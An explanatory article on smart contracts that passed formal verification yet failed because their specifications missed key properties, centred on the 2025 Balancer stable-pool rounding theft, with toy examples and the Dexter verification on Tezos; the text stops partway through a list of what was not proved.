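# Formally verified smart contracts that failed because of flawed specifications

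## What a formal proof about a smart contract covers

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep synchronized. It holds assets and runs exactly as written whenever someone calls it. *A Survey of Smart Contract Formal Specification and Verification* (Tolmach, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a contract on Ethereum, the best-known platform, as an address, a balance and executable code whose functions users invoke by sending transactions. Programmers usually write that code in a language such as Solidity or Vyper. A compiler turns it into bytecode, the low-level instructions of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), and only the bytecode goes onto the blockchain. Every instruction costs a fee, measured in units of gas, so no program can run forever. A transaction either completes or reverts, and a revert undoes all its changes.

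Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification under stated assumptions. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. *KEVM* (Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues, 2018) called smart contracts ideal targets for formal verification because they are short, always terminate and hold a great deal of money, and because their code is public, which lets an attacker rehearse in private before making an irreversible transfer. The paper listed five failures that cost from $400,000 to $200 million each, and judged that formal analysis could have prevented most or all of them. Contracts with proofs have failed since, because such a proof covers only what the specification states and holds only under the stated assumptions.

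Mistakes do more damage partly because deployed code is hard to change. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes code on the EVM as typically immutable. Balancer, a decentralized exchange, says in its documentation that its version 2 core contracts are immutable by design, so an update means deploying new pools and waiting for users to move their money. Old code therefore stays in service. In *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, Baek (2026) found about 2.16 million ether, Ethereum's currency, in a single 3,124-byte contract dating from December 2017. Some teams instead put a small forwarding contract in front of replaceable code, which makes repairs possible but also gives whoever controls the replacement power over the deposits.

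### Pools, loans and prices

Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of exchanges, lending and other financial services run by smart contracts. Most of these services deal in tokens, which are currencies whose ledgers are also smart contracts. On Ethereum, tokens usually follow a common interface called ERC-20. In a lending protocol, lenders deposit tokens to earn interest, and borrowers take them out against collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, the contract lets third parties repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

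An automated market maker is an exchange contract that sets prices by a formula from the assets it holds. Liquidity providers deposit two or more tokens into a shared pool and earn a fee on each trade, and traders swap one token for another against the pool, with no need to find a counterparty. The simplest common formula, as Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, in *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, present it, keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

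x · y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 units of a dollar token, so that their product, k, is 30 million and the quoted price is 3,000 dollars per ether. A trader pays in 20 ether. Ignoring the fee, the pool must now hold 30,000,000 / 120 = 250,000 dollars to keep k constant, so the trader receives 50,000. That is 2,500 per ether, and the next trader faces a price of about 2,083. Traders call this movement slippage. In a pool ten times larger, the same 20 ether would bring in about 58,824 dollars. A real contract must also specify whether each division rounds up or down, because Solidity has only whole-number arithmetic.

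A lending contract gets the value of collateral from an oracle, a source that supplies a contract with outside data, usually prices. Using a pool as an oracle is risky because a large enough trade moves its price. A trader without much money can fund such a trade with a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the transaction reverts, which undoes the loan.

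Reentrancy means calling a contract again before an earlier call to it has finished updating its records. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (Bräm, Eilers and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a token contract that notifies the recipient of a transfer before reducing the sender's balance. When notified, the recipient's code can trigger a second transfer of the same tokens. A reentrancy flaw cost The DAO, an investment fund, $150 million in 2016.

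Before launch, most teams commission an audit, a review of the code by specialists that usually covers only a named version and scope. Many also use fuzzing, which runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs to look for any that break an expected property. Audits and fuzzing can find bugs but can't prove that none remain.

### The theorem and its parts

Let C be the code, M a mathematical model of the machine that executes it, A the environment assumptions and S the specification. The theorem behind a claim of verification has this form:

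for every execution e of C under M: if A holds of e, then S holds of e

A formal proof is much stronger than a test result because it covers every execution, including those nobody thought of. But each of the four letters limits it.

A proof about a contract's source code may not hold for the compiled bytecode that runs. In July 2023 attackers drained tens of millions of dollars from pools of the exchange Curve. The pools' source code put every function that moves liquidity under one shared reentrancy lock, but three versions of the Vyper compiler gave each function a separate lock, so the other functions could still be called while one was running. The defect was only in the bytecode, and Baek observes that a proof about the source code that trusted the compiler would have certified the lock.

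People write the model too, and can get it wrong. The usual safeguard is to make it executable and run it on the conformance tests that Ethereum publishes for its own software. Baek's model passes all 34,205 test cases that involve only rules in force since May 2025. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) reports similar testing of another model, for an earlier set of rules.

An environment assumption is something the proof takes for granted about what lies outside the verified code. A proof can make many such assumptions. For example, Baek's theorem that holders of wrapped ether can withdraw it has 27 explicit hypotheses and nine conclusions. One hypothesis, that all the ether in existence amounts to fewer than 2²⁵⁶ of its smallest units, is safe to accept. A premise in the same paper's work on the exchange Uniswap V2 needs more scrutiny, because the guarantee about the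 value of a provider's share depends on how the traded tokens, which third parties wrote, respond to the exchange's calls.

The specification is a set of properties, each a single statement such as "no user can withdraw more than they are owed". Some properties are invariants, which must hold after every possible operation. A functional specification instead describes the result each function must give for each input, for instance that a transfer of 5 lowers one balance by 5 and raises another by 5. Tolmach and colleagues found that the vast majority of contracts had no formal specification.

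The formula does not include the designers' intention. That intention exists in conversations, documents and people's heads, and nobody can prove that S captures it because it is not a mathematical object. Certora, which verifies contracts with its own prover (software that searches for a proof of a property or for a case that breaks it), has warned in a client report that the tool "does not check any cases not covered by the specification". In *Finding Bugs Automatically in Smart Contracts with Parameterized Invariants* (2020), Bernardi, Dor and colleagues, most of them Certora staff, called stating the properties the hardest part of the whole process. Six years later, AI agents wrote Baek's proofs in fifteen days, but the bottleneck was still knowing that the statements meant what they should.

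A valid theorem can fall short of the intention in four ways.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | The designers wanted a property but did not put it into the specification | No rule forbids spending another user's balance |
| Wrong property | The specification demands something the designers did not want | The rule sets a fee of 3% where they meant 0.3% |
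| False assumption | The proof relies on something untrue of the real system | The proof supposes that tokens never call back, and one does |
| Vacuous rule | The rule passes whatever the code does | The rule applies only to numbers above 2 and below 1 |

The last example comes from Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a manual page on automatic warnings for such mistakes. People often discover a wrong property when correct code fails it and they investigate. A wrong property does harm when the code contains the same error, because the code then passes. Verification gives no sign that a property is missing.

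### Proving an invariant by induction

A contract may receive millions of calls in any order, and no tool can try every sequence. A prover can use induction instead, and Certora's *Invariants* sets out the two checks this requires. The first is that the invariant holds after the constructor, the function that sets the contract up, has run. The second is that, from any state in which the invariant holds, it still holds after any one function runs with any arguments. If both checks succeed, the invariant holds after zero calls, therefore after one, and so on for any number of calls.

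Sagiv and colleagues show the second check catching a bug. Their invariant is that a token's recorded total equals the sum of all balances. The transfer function reads the sender's and recipient's balances before writing either new value. If Alice has 20 tokens and sends 18 to herself, the function writes her balance as 2 and then overwrites it with 38, creating 18 extra tokens. The prover returns this case as a counterexample. The proof succeeds when the function writes the sender's new balance before reading the recipient's.

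Sometimes the check fails although the contract is sound. Teaching slides from Certora use the invariant that Alice's and Bob's balances together never exceed the total supply. This is true of any sensible token, but the proof by induction fails. The invariant allows a state in which the supply is 100, Alice and Bob have 10 each, and Chuck has 500. No sequence of calls leads to that state, but from it Chuck can send Alice all 500, which breaks the invariant. A stronger invariant that adds up everyone's balance solves the problem. Stating it takes some care because the number of accounts has no limit. *Summing Up Smart Transitions* (Elad, Rain and colleagues, 2021) extended first-order logic to express such sums.

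The induction is sound only if it covers every call that could break the invariant. Certora's tool lets users add assumptions to the second check or skip a function that takes too long. According to the manual, either step can cause the tool to accept an invariant that the contract can violate. The prover also checks only the main contract's functions, so it can miss violations caused by calls to other contracts. For example, an invariant that a contract's own record of a token's supply matches the real supply passes, even though a direct call to the token contract can break it.

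What a proof covers also depends on when its invariants have to hold. Halfway through a transfer, the sum of balances is briefly wrong, which is harmless unless the contract calls outside code at that moment. Bräm and colleagues therefore require invariants to hold wherever control leaves the contract, as well as at the end of each function.

### Three kinds of tool

K is a framework for defining programming languages precisely. A definition in K specifies the language's syntax, the layout of the machine's state, and the rules that rewrite one state into the next. KEVM is the K definition of the EVM. Its state has more than 70 compartments, including the stack, the remaining gas and each account's storage. The rule for addition, for example, adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 2²⁵⁶, because EVM numbers wrap around at that point. K generates both an interpreter and a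 verifier from this definition. The verifier runs the same rules as the interpreter, but on symbols that stand for arbitrary values. Hildenbrandt and colleagues ran the interpreter on Ethereum's official tests, and because the rules are shared, any confidence in them based on the results also applies to the verifier. They then used it to verify two ERC-20 tokens written in different languages.

Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant. A person states definitions and theorems in its logical language and builds the proof interactively, while a small core program checks every step. This is laborious, but it can prove statements that automatic tools can't. *Money grows on (proof-)trees* (2021) used Coq on three token contracts for Tezos, another blockchain, to prove properties such as that the function reporting the total supply gives the true figure. Most contracts keep a running tally for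 efficiency, so the proof needs its own definition of the real sum to compare with the tally. One of the paper's properties took 115 lines of Coq for each of two contracts and 139 for the third, where about half the lines were boilerplate. Baek and Nethermind work in Lean, a proof assistant of the same family.

The Certora Prover automates the search. Its user writes rules in a special language, and the tool combines them with the bytecode into one large formula that describes every way of breaking a rule. General-purpose programs called SMT solvers then look for values that satisfy the formula. For example, x·x > 4 has a solution, such as x = 3, whereas x·x + 1 < 0 has none (Certora, 2022). A solution to the tool's formula is a concrete scenario in which the contract breaks the rule, and if the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds.

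The solver may also run out of time, because multiplying and dividing unknown quantities is hard for it and exchanges do both often. Sagiv and colleagues describe a rule for Uniswap that timed out on the original code, which contained around 90 such operations. They replaced the hardest functions with summaries that stated only a few of their properties, such as that a higher input gives a higher output. Three hard operations remained, and the proof took 36 minutes. The proof still holds for the original code as long as the real functions have the properties stated in the summaries. That has to be checked separately, and the white paper notes that users sometimes find it useful to skip this check. The same paper asserts that a prover, unlike a human auditor, never makes reasoning errors, but even if this is true, it applies only to the step from assumptions to conclusion.

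### A vault that passes its proof

The following toy vault, adapted from a deliberately bad token in Bräm and colleagues' paper, shows how little a correct proof can guarantee. The vault records each user's balance and the total supply, all of which start at zero. Amounts are too small to overflow.

| Function | What it checks | Sum of balances | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| deposit(a) | The caller has paid in a | rises by a | rises by a |
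| withdraw(a) | The caller's balance is at least a | falls by a | falls by a |
| move(from, to, a) | The balance of "from" is at least a | unchanged | unchanged |

The invariant to prove is that the sum of balances never exceeds total supply. It holds at the start, when both are zero. A deposit raises both by the same amount, and a withdrawal lowers both by the same amount. A move takes an amount a from one balance and adds it to another, which changes neither the sum nor the total supply. Since every function preserves the invariant, this is a complete and correct proof by induction that it always holds.

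Suppose Alice has 70 and Bob has 30, for a total supply of 100. Bob calls move(Alice, Bob, 70). The function checks that Alice has 70 but does not check who is calling. Bob's balance is now 100, Alice's is 0, and the sum is still 100. Bob then withdraws everything, which reduces both sides of the inequality to zero, so the vault's invariant holds throughout.

The inequality above is a realistic invariant. The most common invariant in the literature that Tolmach and colleagues surveyed was a similar one, that user balances sum to the token supply. It rules out disasters, above all the creation of tokens from nothing. According to Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), Certora had proved the inequality itself for Balancer's stable pools before the exchange was hacked in November 2025. Bloomberg reported that the thieves took more than $100 million.

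What the vault lacks is a property about ownership: a caller may raise anyone's balance but may lower only their own. Certora's *The Bank*, a tutorial, contains a rule to that effect. In symbols, if b(u) is the balance of user u before a call and b′(u) the balance after it, then

b′(u) ≥ b(u) for every user u other than the caller

Given this rule, a prover would return Bob's call as a counterexample. The fix is to make the move function also check that the caller is "from". However, ERC-20 lets an owner authorize someone else to spend on their behalf, so the rule as written would reject a legitimate token. Whoever adds an exception must limit it to spending the owner has authorized.

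Bräm and colleagues build ownership into their verifier for Vyper contracts. By default, it assumes that nobody can duplicate a resource or take it from its owner without consent, and it reports code that breaks this rule even when the programmer specified nothing. This check would have protected Alice, but it would not determine whether an exchange gives a fair price, because that depends on the exchange.

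Even with the ownership rule, the vault's specification is weak. If all three functions always reverted, nothing would ever change, so both properties would hold, but nobody could get any money out. Baek makes the same point about invariants in general, and therefore also proves that certain withdrawals succeed.

### Proofs, audits and thefts

Among the documented failures, the strongest evidence about proofs comes from contracts that had been through formal verification and were still robbed, such as Balancer's stable pools.

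In other cases someone found the flaw in a verified contract before any theft. This happened with Dexter, an exchange on Tezos, with the lending protocol Notional, and with the auction contracts of MakerDAO, the protocol behind the dollar token DAI. Auditors, bounty hunters, and Bernardi and colleagues all found the same bugs in a test version of the MakerDAO contracts. As at Balancer, the specifications did not match what was intended, but here luck or diligence prevented theft.

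Finally, some contracts had audits but no formal proof, so their losses are not evidence against formal verification. These cases are still worth studying because the attack often exploited a false assumption about tokens, prices or operators that a proof would also have had to make.

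## Choosing the properties to prove: the Balancer theft of 2025

On November 3, 2025, attackers began draining the stable pools in version 2 of Balancer, and copycats joined in while Balancer was unable to pause the protocol. Losses came to about $128.6 million, according to The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds*. Rescuers salvaged roughly $28 million, and the staking service StakeWise recovered $19.7 million of that. According to *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal by Xeonus and 0xDanko for returning the rest, outside volunteers recovered about $3.9 million. Balancer, working with Certora, withdrew the remaining $4.1 million from pools that were at risk but had not yet been attacked.

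In March 2026, Balancer co-founder Martinelli announced in *On the Future of Balancer* that the company that built the protocol would close, and gave the legal exposure from the theft as a reason. Six months later, Harrison (2026) reported in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* that there was a proposal to wind down the protocol itself.

The flaw was in how the pools priced swaps, which the properties Certora had proved for them did not cover. Nothing published suggests an error in the proofs themselves.

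### How the pools set their prices

Most of the pools the attackers targeted were Composable Stable Pools. Each holds tokens that should trade near parity or at a known exchange rate, such as ether and a token representing staked ether. Depositors receive pool tokens, which are shares in the pool's holdings. Stable pools replace the constant-product formula with a flatter curve, taken from the exchange Curve, so that even large trades hardly move the price.

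The formula turns the pool's balances into a single number, D, which represents the pool's total value. A swap has to leave D as it was, fees aside. Most accounts of the theft call D the pool's invariant, but it is a quantity and not a property for a prover to check. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025), by a blockchain security firm, gives the approximate price of a share:

price of a pool token = D / number of pool tokens

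Anything that lowers D on paper therefore makes pool tokens cheaper, even if nobody has withdrawn any money.

A composable pool lets traders swap its own pool token as well as the tokens it holds. Balancer's vault, a single contract that keeps the tokens of every pool, accepts swaps in batches and settles only the net result at the end, so a trader can owe pool tokens they never had midway through a batch.

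Before applying the formula, the code multiplies each amount by a scaling factor, which accounts for the token's decimal places and exchange rate. Afterwards it converts the result back. Amounts are whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, so the code must round any fraction. The usual rule is to favor the pool by rounding up what a trader pays in and rounding down what a trader takes out.

The flaw affected trades in which the trader named the exact amount to receive. The code scaled that amount, calculated the payment from the scaled figure, and then delivered the amount requested. Rounding the scaled figure down reduced the payment but not the amount delivered, so the trader paid slightly too little. Certora explains that the code should have rounded up here. BlockSec adds that the scaling step could only round down, whereas the conversion back could round in either direction as needed.

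Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attack. A request for 17 units of a token with an exchange rate of about 1.058 should count as 17.99 units, but the code rounded it down to 17, losing the whole 5.8% premium. The code would have counted a request for 17 million units as 17,988,250, about 0.95 below the exact figure. The error is almost a full unit in both cases, but in the second it is only one part in 19 million.

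With normal balances, the fees on a swap are worth far more than a rounding error of a fraction of a unit. To get around this, the attackers first went into debt in pool tokens and withdrew nearly everything the pool held. With so little left, errors of one unit moved D by whole percentage points, and the attackers could make many swaps in a single batch. The price of a pool token fell with D, and the attackers settled their debt at the lower price.

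*How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) attributes the error to the scaling of the pool's balances. Certora, BlockSec and OpenZeppelin attribute it to the scaling of the requested amount, and BlockSec reports that Balancer's preliminary account confirms BlockSec's analysis. In both explanations, D fell when it should have stayed the same.

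Balancer's programmers knew about the rounding. In a comment beside the function, they acknowledged that the right direction would vary, but wrote that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal" and that no error would arise unless another contract overrode the scaling factor. That was true at the time, because the factors adjusted only for decimal places, and multiplying by a power of ten leaves no fraction. According to Brener and colleagues, one type of pool began to include exchange rates in its scaling factors in July 2021. On September 20, Balancer added the pool that it later renamed the Composable Stable Pool, which did the same. The new pools violated an environment assumption that the programmers had recorded in plain English in the comment.

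### What Certora proved in 2022

Certora worked on the stable pools from June to September 2022. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) names one version of the code and three contracts, and says that the Prover showed the implementation to be correct "with respect to the formal rules" that Balancer and Certora had written. The work uncovered bugs, and two researchers also read the code by hand. Certora's later account gives the two main results:

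1. Users' pool-token balances never sum to more than the total supply, as in the toy vault.
2. Nobody can mint new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

These solvency properties rule out counterfeit shares but not a swap at the wrong price. Suppose a toy pool trades tokens A and B one for one, charges no fee, and holds 100 of each to back 200 pool tokens. A bug in its code makes it charge one unit too few whenever a trader asks for an exact amount of output. A trader can then buy 10 B for 9 A and sell the 10 B back for 10 A.

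| | At the start | After buying 10 B | After selling 10 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the pool | 100 | 109 | 99 |
| B in the pool | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Total supply of pool tokens | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Sum of users' pool-token balances | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Assets per pool token | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The first property holds because nobody's pool tokens moved, and the second holds because nobody minted any. But the trader still gained one A at the depositors' expense.

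The real attackers did trade in pool tokens, but that does not make the second property any more likely to have detected the attack. Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs, explains in its *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* that Balancer sets up its pools with a large stock of pool tokens already minted. Someone who buys pool tokens in a swap receives them from this stock, so a rule about minting need not apply. Certora itself concluded that the two properties "did not constrain the relationship between individual swaps or rounding behavior".

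The proofs were also limited because Certora had replaced the functions of StableMath, the library that contains the pool formula, with a simplified model. According to Certora, this made the proofs easier but can also hide small rounding errors that build up. The simplification probably wasn't why the code passed, since the exact formula would also have satisfied the two solvency properties. It would have mattered if somebody had added a property about prices. Suppose the model requires only that a larger output have a larger input. Code that charges 9 for 10 units and 10 for 11 units fits this model, and so does code that charges the right price. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether a trader makes a profit. A prover using it will report gains that the real formula doesn't allow, and the engineers then have to put back some of the mathematics they removed.

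### Two properties that the flaw would have broken

After the theft, Certora named two properties that would have caught the error. The first is that swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the trader started with. The toy pool violates this property, because the trader begins with 9 A and ends with 10 A.

The second is that no user operation lowers the value of a pool token. If D and T are the pool's value and its supply of pool tokens before an operation, and D′ and T′ are the same quantities afterwards, then

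D′ / T′ ≥ D / T

The toy pool violates this property at the first swap, when 200/200 becomes 199/200. A prover would have returned that swap as a counterexample without any hint to check nearly empty pools, because its solver treats a balance of 18 units no differently from a balance of billions.

The share-value property is the stronger of the two. Suppose a trader buys some B with A and later sells the same amount of B back. The pool then holds as much B as before, and the number of pool tokens hasn't changed. If a pool token has not lost value, D has not fallen. Since D increases when any balance increases, the pool must hold at least as much A as at the start, so the trader has gained nothing. This argument holds only if D is exact. A specification that takes D from the contract's own rounded arithmetic can contain the same error it is meant to detect.

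A pool can satisfy the round-trip rule even if a single swap leaves its depositors short. Suppose a pool with Balancer's rounding always trades exactly at the exchange rate, and a buyer again requests 17 units. The buyer pays 17 for tokens worth 17.99. On the way back, the code drops the same fraction from the amount paid in, so the buyer receives 17 and breaks even, although the depositors were almost a unit short between the two swaps. In Balancer's real pools the price also moves with the balances, and Certora judges that the round-trip rule would have exposed the flaw there. But the result of such a rule can depend on the formula in the model.

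By induction, the share-value property also covers attacks with any number of operations, whereas the round-trip rule covers only two swaps. But the share-value property is harder to prove, because the contract finds D by successive approximation and the inequality adds more multiplication and division, which slow SMT solvers down. The property also needs a special case for an empty pool, where T is zero and the ratio is undefined. That case deserves care because one of the two bugs behind a 2023 theft from Balancer was a price that reset when the supply reached zero.

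### The audit record and the question of hindsight

Certora presents the two properties "with hindsight", but much of what they express had been reported years earlier. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a review of the exchange's first version, reported that rounding errors "are not always in favor of the pool". In its example, a user buying a share of a pool pays 35.71429 tokens, about 0.0000046 less than the exact price. The auditors rated the finding as low severity because gas would normally cost more than anyone could gain, but warned that exploiting such errors might be profitable under extreme conditions. They recommended making every error favor the pool, so that nobody would have to worry about attackers splitting or batching their transactions.

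Four firms then carried out a series of reviews of version 2. The table draws on Balancer's list of these reviews and on the firms' statements since the theft. Most of the firms have a reputation to protect, but the scopes and dates of the reviews are easy to check.

| Date | Reviewer | Subject | Bearing on the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Vault, weighted pools, stable pools | Code rounded down, but scaling factors did not yet include exchange rates |
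| April 2021 | Trail of Bits | The same contracts | Fuzzing found similar rounding errors; the later flaw was absent |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin | Changes to the stable pool and StableMath | Pools with exchange rates were outside the scope |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits | Linear pools and the Stable Phantom Pool | Reported the rounding problem, with "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits | Composable Stable Pools | StableMath was outside the scope |
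| June–September 2022 | Certora | Composable Stable Pools | Proved two solvency properties with StableMath simplified |

Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says that the thieves used a vulnerability that the firm had reported in its October 2021 review. Its auditors found the vulnerability in linear pools, which exchange a token for its interest-bearing version, but could not tell whether anyone could profit from it there. They recommended fuzzing to confirm the rounding direction of every operation. Trail of Bits describes the work as a review of linear pools, but Balancer's list also includes the Stable Phantom Pool, since renamed the Composable Stable Pool. When the firm reviewed that pool a year later, the mathematics library was explicitly out of scope.

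Nobody involved behaved unreasonably by the standards of the time. OpenZeppelin's second audit was still under way when Balancer added its linear pools, and the Stable Phantom Pool followed ten days after the audit ended. Trail of Bits argues that in 2021 and 2022 the industry did not treat rounding as a serious risk, since the biggest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access controls. The firm rated the linear pools' arithmetic "Moderate" in 2021, but would now rate any code without a full rounding strategy "Weak".

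By August 2023 this defense no longer worked. On August 11 an outside researcher reported a rounding error in Balancer's linear pools that put $242 million at risk, according to Immunefi. The report described the same combination as in the later theft: a rounding error, a debt in pool tokens that is due only at the end of a batch, and balances close to zero. Balancer paid a $1 million bounty and helped users withdraw, which reduced the amount at risk to $40 million. Attackers still stole some of what remained. BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023) counted about $2.12 million stolen from Balancer and from Beethoven X, an exchange built on a copy of Balancer's code.

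So even in 2022, people could have chosen these properties without hindsight. An audit of the first version had included the rounding rule, and a comment in Balancer's own code acknowledged that the direction of rounding mattered. But nobody had yet shown that errors of one unit could be worth millions, so a few months of verification went to solvency first. This was shown in 2023, which left more than two years to check the other pools. On the day of the theft, Certora found the cause two and a quarter hours after noticing the attack, which suggests that the flaw was not especially hard to find for someone who knew it existed.

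It is less clear whether Certora could have completed the proofs in 2022 if it had chosen these properties. It had difficulty with the same mathematics when it worked on the next version of Balancer.

### What Certora proved for version 3

Balancer redesigned the exchange with Certora's help. In version 3, every pool calculates with 18 decimal places, and the vault does the scaling for all of them. The developers removed composable pools and gave every calculation an explicit rounding direction. After the theft, Certora and Trail of Bits each checked that version 3 does not contain the flaw.

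Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) describes a manual audit of all the contracts and a proof that they satisfy rules that Certora's team wrote. The code changed during the work, so from August 3 to September 4, 2024, the audit followed the latest version. One of the rules was a round-trip property, which Certora proved for a simplified version of the pools because the vault was still too complex for the Prover. The team added tests where the calculations prevented an end-to-end proof.

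This is an improvement on 2022 because at least one proved property now concerns what traders pay. But nobody has published a proof that traders cannot gain from a round trip through the full vault with the actual pool formulas. In its account, Certora also mentions no proof of the share-value property for version 3. Certora says that its rule does not exclude every exploit but makes this kind highly unlikely. How convincing that is depends on how closely the simplified pools follow the real price curves, because a pool with a fixed exchange rate can pass the test with the rounding error still in it.

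Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024), a six-week review dated a month after Certora's report, found 21 issues. Three were high-severity, and each would have let an attacker drain the vault. They involved a leftover approval, reserves that weren't updated when someone collected fees, and the buffers that had replaced composable pools. None of the three involved swap prices, so a round-trip rule would not have caught them.

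### Deriving properties

One way to list the properties to prove is to ask what each person who relies on the contract could lose. For an exchange like Balancer, the list might begin as follows.

| Who | What they could lose | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | The value of their share | No user operation lowers the value of a pool token |
| Depositor | Access to their money | Whoever holds pool tokens can redeem them |
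| Trader | Money on a bad price | A swap delivers at least the agreed minimum or reverts |
| Another protocol that accepts pool tokens | Money lent or paid at a false price | The reported price matches the assets per pool token, even in the middle of a batch |

Certora's two solvency properties protect depositors against counterfeit shares. They would not appear in this table as they stand, because a depositor cares about the number of shares only insofar as it affects a share's value. Starting from the contract's variables leads to properties about sums and totals, but the share-value property follows fairly directly from the loss.

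Checklists help widen the search for properties. *List of properties of the eBTC protocol, following the categorization by Certora*, written for a protocol that issues a token against collateral, sorts properties into five groups. Valid states are the combinations of values the contract may hold, and state transitions are the permitted moves between them. Variable transitions restrict how a single quantity may change, such as by only letting it rise. High-level properties are guarantees about the whole system, and unit tests describe what one function does. The first entries for eBTC are accounting checks, such as that the recorded debt equals the token's total supply. The share-value property is a variable transition, and anyone listing properties of that kind for a Balancer pool would at least have had to ask which quantities should never fall.

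Other properties worth proving concern sequences of operations. Barda and colleagues say Balancer's flaw survived because tests covered individual operations but not the combined effect of many. Several questions apply to almost any financial contract. Can a user gain by performing an operation and then undoing it? Is it cheaper to make a hundred small swaps than one large one? Can someone profit by depositing and immediately withdrawing, or by doing something while they still owe the contract money?

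Trail of Bits goes further, saying that the rule "rounding must favor the protocol" is no longer sufficient because it misses cases that arise over several operations. This seems to conflict with OpenZeppelin's earlier advice that consistent rounding in the pool's favor would make splitting and batching harmless, but the two are compatible if the rule applies to what people finally pay and receive. The rule is ambiguous when applied to each step of a calculation. The requested output in Balancer's code was an amount leaving the pool, which one would normally round down, but it was also used to calculate a payment, so it needed to be rounded up. Trail of Bits recommends writing down the required rounding direction for every operation, with an informal argument for each, and then testing the list.

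Past thefts are the third source of properties, and the one that takes the least effort to use. Attackers reuse methods that work. A rounding flaw that they exploited to empty the lending protocol Hundred Finance in 2023 also served against Sonne Finance in one of the biggest thefts of 2024. Trail of Bits therefore advises teams to revisit their tests after every new kind of incident. Spearbit (2024), a security firm reviewing a copy of Balancer v2, listed the original's past problems, which included duplicate reward claims and a bug that gave callers powers they should not have had. Such a list is most useful if each entry becomes a general property. For example, "Linear pools must not round this amount down" would have protected only linear pools, while "No operation lowers the value of a share" would also have applied to the pools that attackers emptied in 2025.

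Even a general property drawn from one theft can fail to rule out a similar one. In the 2023 attack that BlockSec analyzed, the thieves used rounding to push the price of one pool's token up by a factor of about 40, and a second pool accepted the inflated price. A rule that the value of a share never falls would allow that increase. An upper limit is harder to state because trading fees legitimately raise the value of a share too, so someone has to decide how large a rise within a single transaction is plausible.

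## Specifying a contract function by function: Dexter and MakerDAO's auctions

A functional specification states the result each function must give for each input. Writing one takes less creativity than finding a property such as "no operation lowers the value of a share", because the specifier can work through the existing list of functions. The specification is also more complete than a handful of invariants because it covers every function.

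The weakness shows up in the toy vault. A functional specification of its move function might read:

> move(from, to, a) succeeds exactly when the balance of "from" is at least a. It then lowers that balance by a, raises the balance of "to" by a, and changes nothing else.

The code matches this entry exactly, so a prover would accept it for every input, including the call in which Bob moves Alice's 70 units to himself. The prover only compares the code with the entry, so it can't detect a flaw they share. A reader who asks who may make the call will spot the problem at once.

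### What Nomadic Labs proved about Dexter

Dexter is an exchange on the Tezos blockchain where users trade tez, the blockchain's currency, for other tokens by the constant-product formula. The tokens follow FA1.2, a standard similar to ERC-20. The developer, camlCase, released Dexter on September 30, 2020, after testing the contract extensively on generated inputs. By then, Trail of Bits had audited the contract, and Nomadic Labs, a company that works on the Tezos protocol, had proved that it met a functional specification.

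Three separate teams specified, coded and proved the contract. A specifier at Nomadic Labs worked with camlCase on an informal English specification, then translated it into Coq. camlCase wrote the code, and two verifiers proved that it met the formal specification. A verifier who found a mismatch between the code and the specification had to agree with the other teams on what the contract should do before changing either one. Time ran short, so the specifier also helped prove three of the 11 entrypoints, the Tezos name for functions that users can call.

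The verifiers used Mi-Cho-Coq, a Coq model of Michelson, the low-level language in which Tezos contracts run. It calculates weakest preconditions, meaning the least that must be true before code runs to guarantee a given result. For example, if the code subtracts 5 from a balance and the result must not be negative, the balance must start at 5 or more. Applying this method to a whole entrypoint turns a question about a program into a statement of ordinary logic, which the verifiers can prove without following every movement of data on the stack.

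| Part of the Coq development | Lines |
|---|---|
| Importing the contract | 272 |
| Specification | 775 |
| Proofs of the main theorems | 919 |
| 76 supporting lemmas | 1,017 |
| Total | 2,983 |

Nomadic Labs spent two person-weeks on the informal and formal specifications and four on the final proof. That is little effort for a contract that was to hold other people's money, and the work caught errors. In some places the code lacked a parameter check that the informal specification required, which can be a security problem. In others, one of the two specifications lacked the check. Some entrypoints also accepted an order that arrived exactly at its deadline, although the specification required them to reject it.

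Another error was in the order of payments. When a user sold tokens for tez, Dexter was supposed to send the tez before collecting the tokens, but the code did the reverse. Nobody could have exploited this directly, but if the seller was a contract, its programmer might have relied on the documented order and tried to spend tokens that Dexter had already taken. Trail of Bits or camlCase's testers could easily have missed this, since both orders end with the same balances. Comparing the code with the specification line by line is the right way to find it. The released version contained none of these errors.

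In the same announcement, Nomadic Labs listed what it had not proved:

- **Soundness of the specification.** Nobody had shown that the specification agreed with "common sense" economic properties. The example Nomadic Labs gave was that an attacker can't remove a liquidity provider's funds without permission. It warned that a specification's author might allow such a theft through simple error or a poor understanding of the system.
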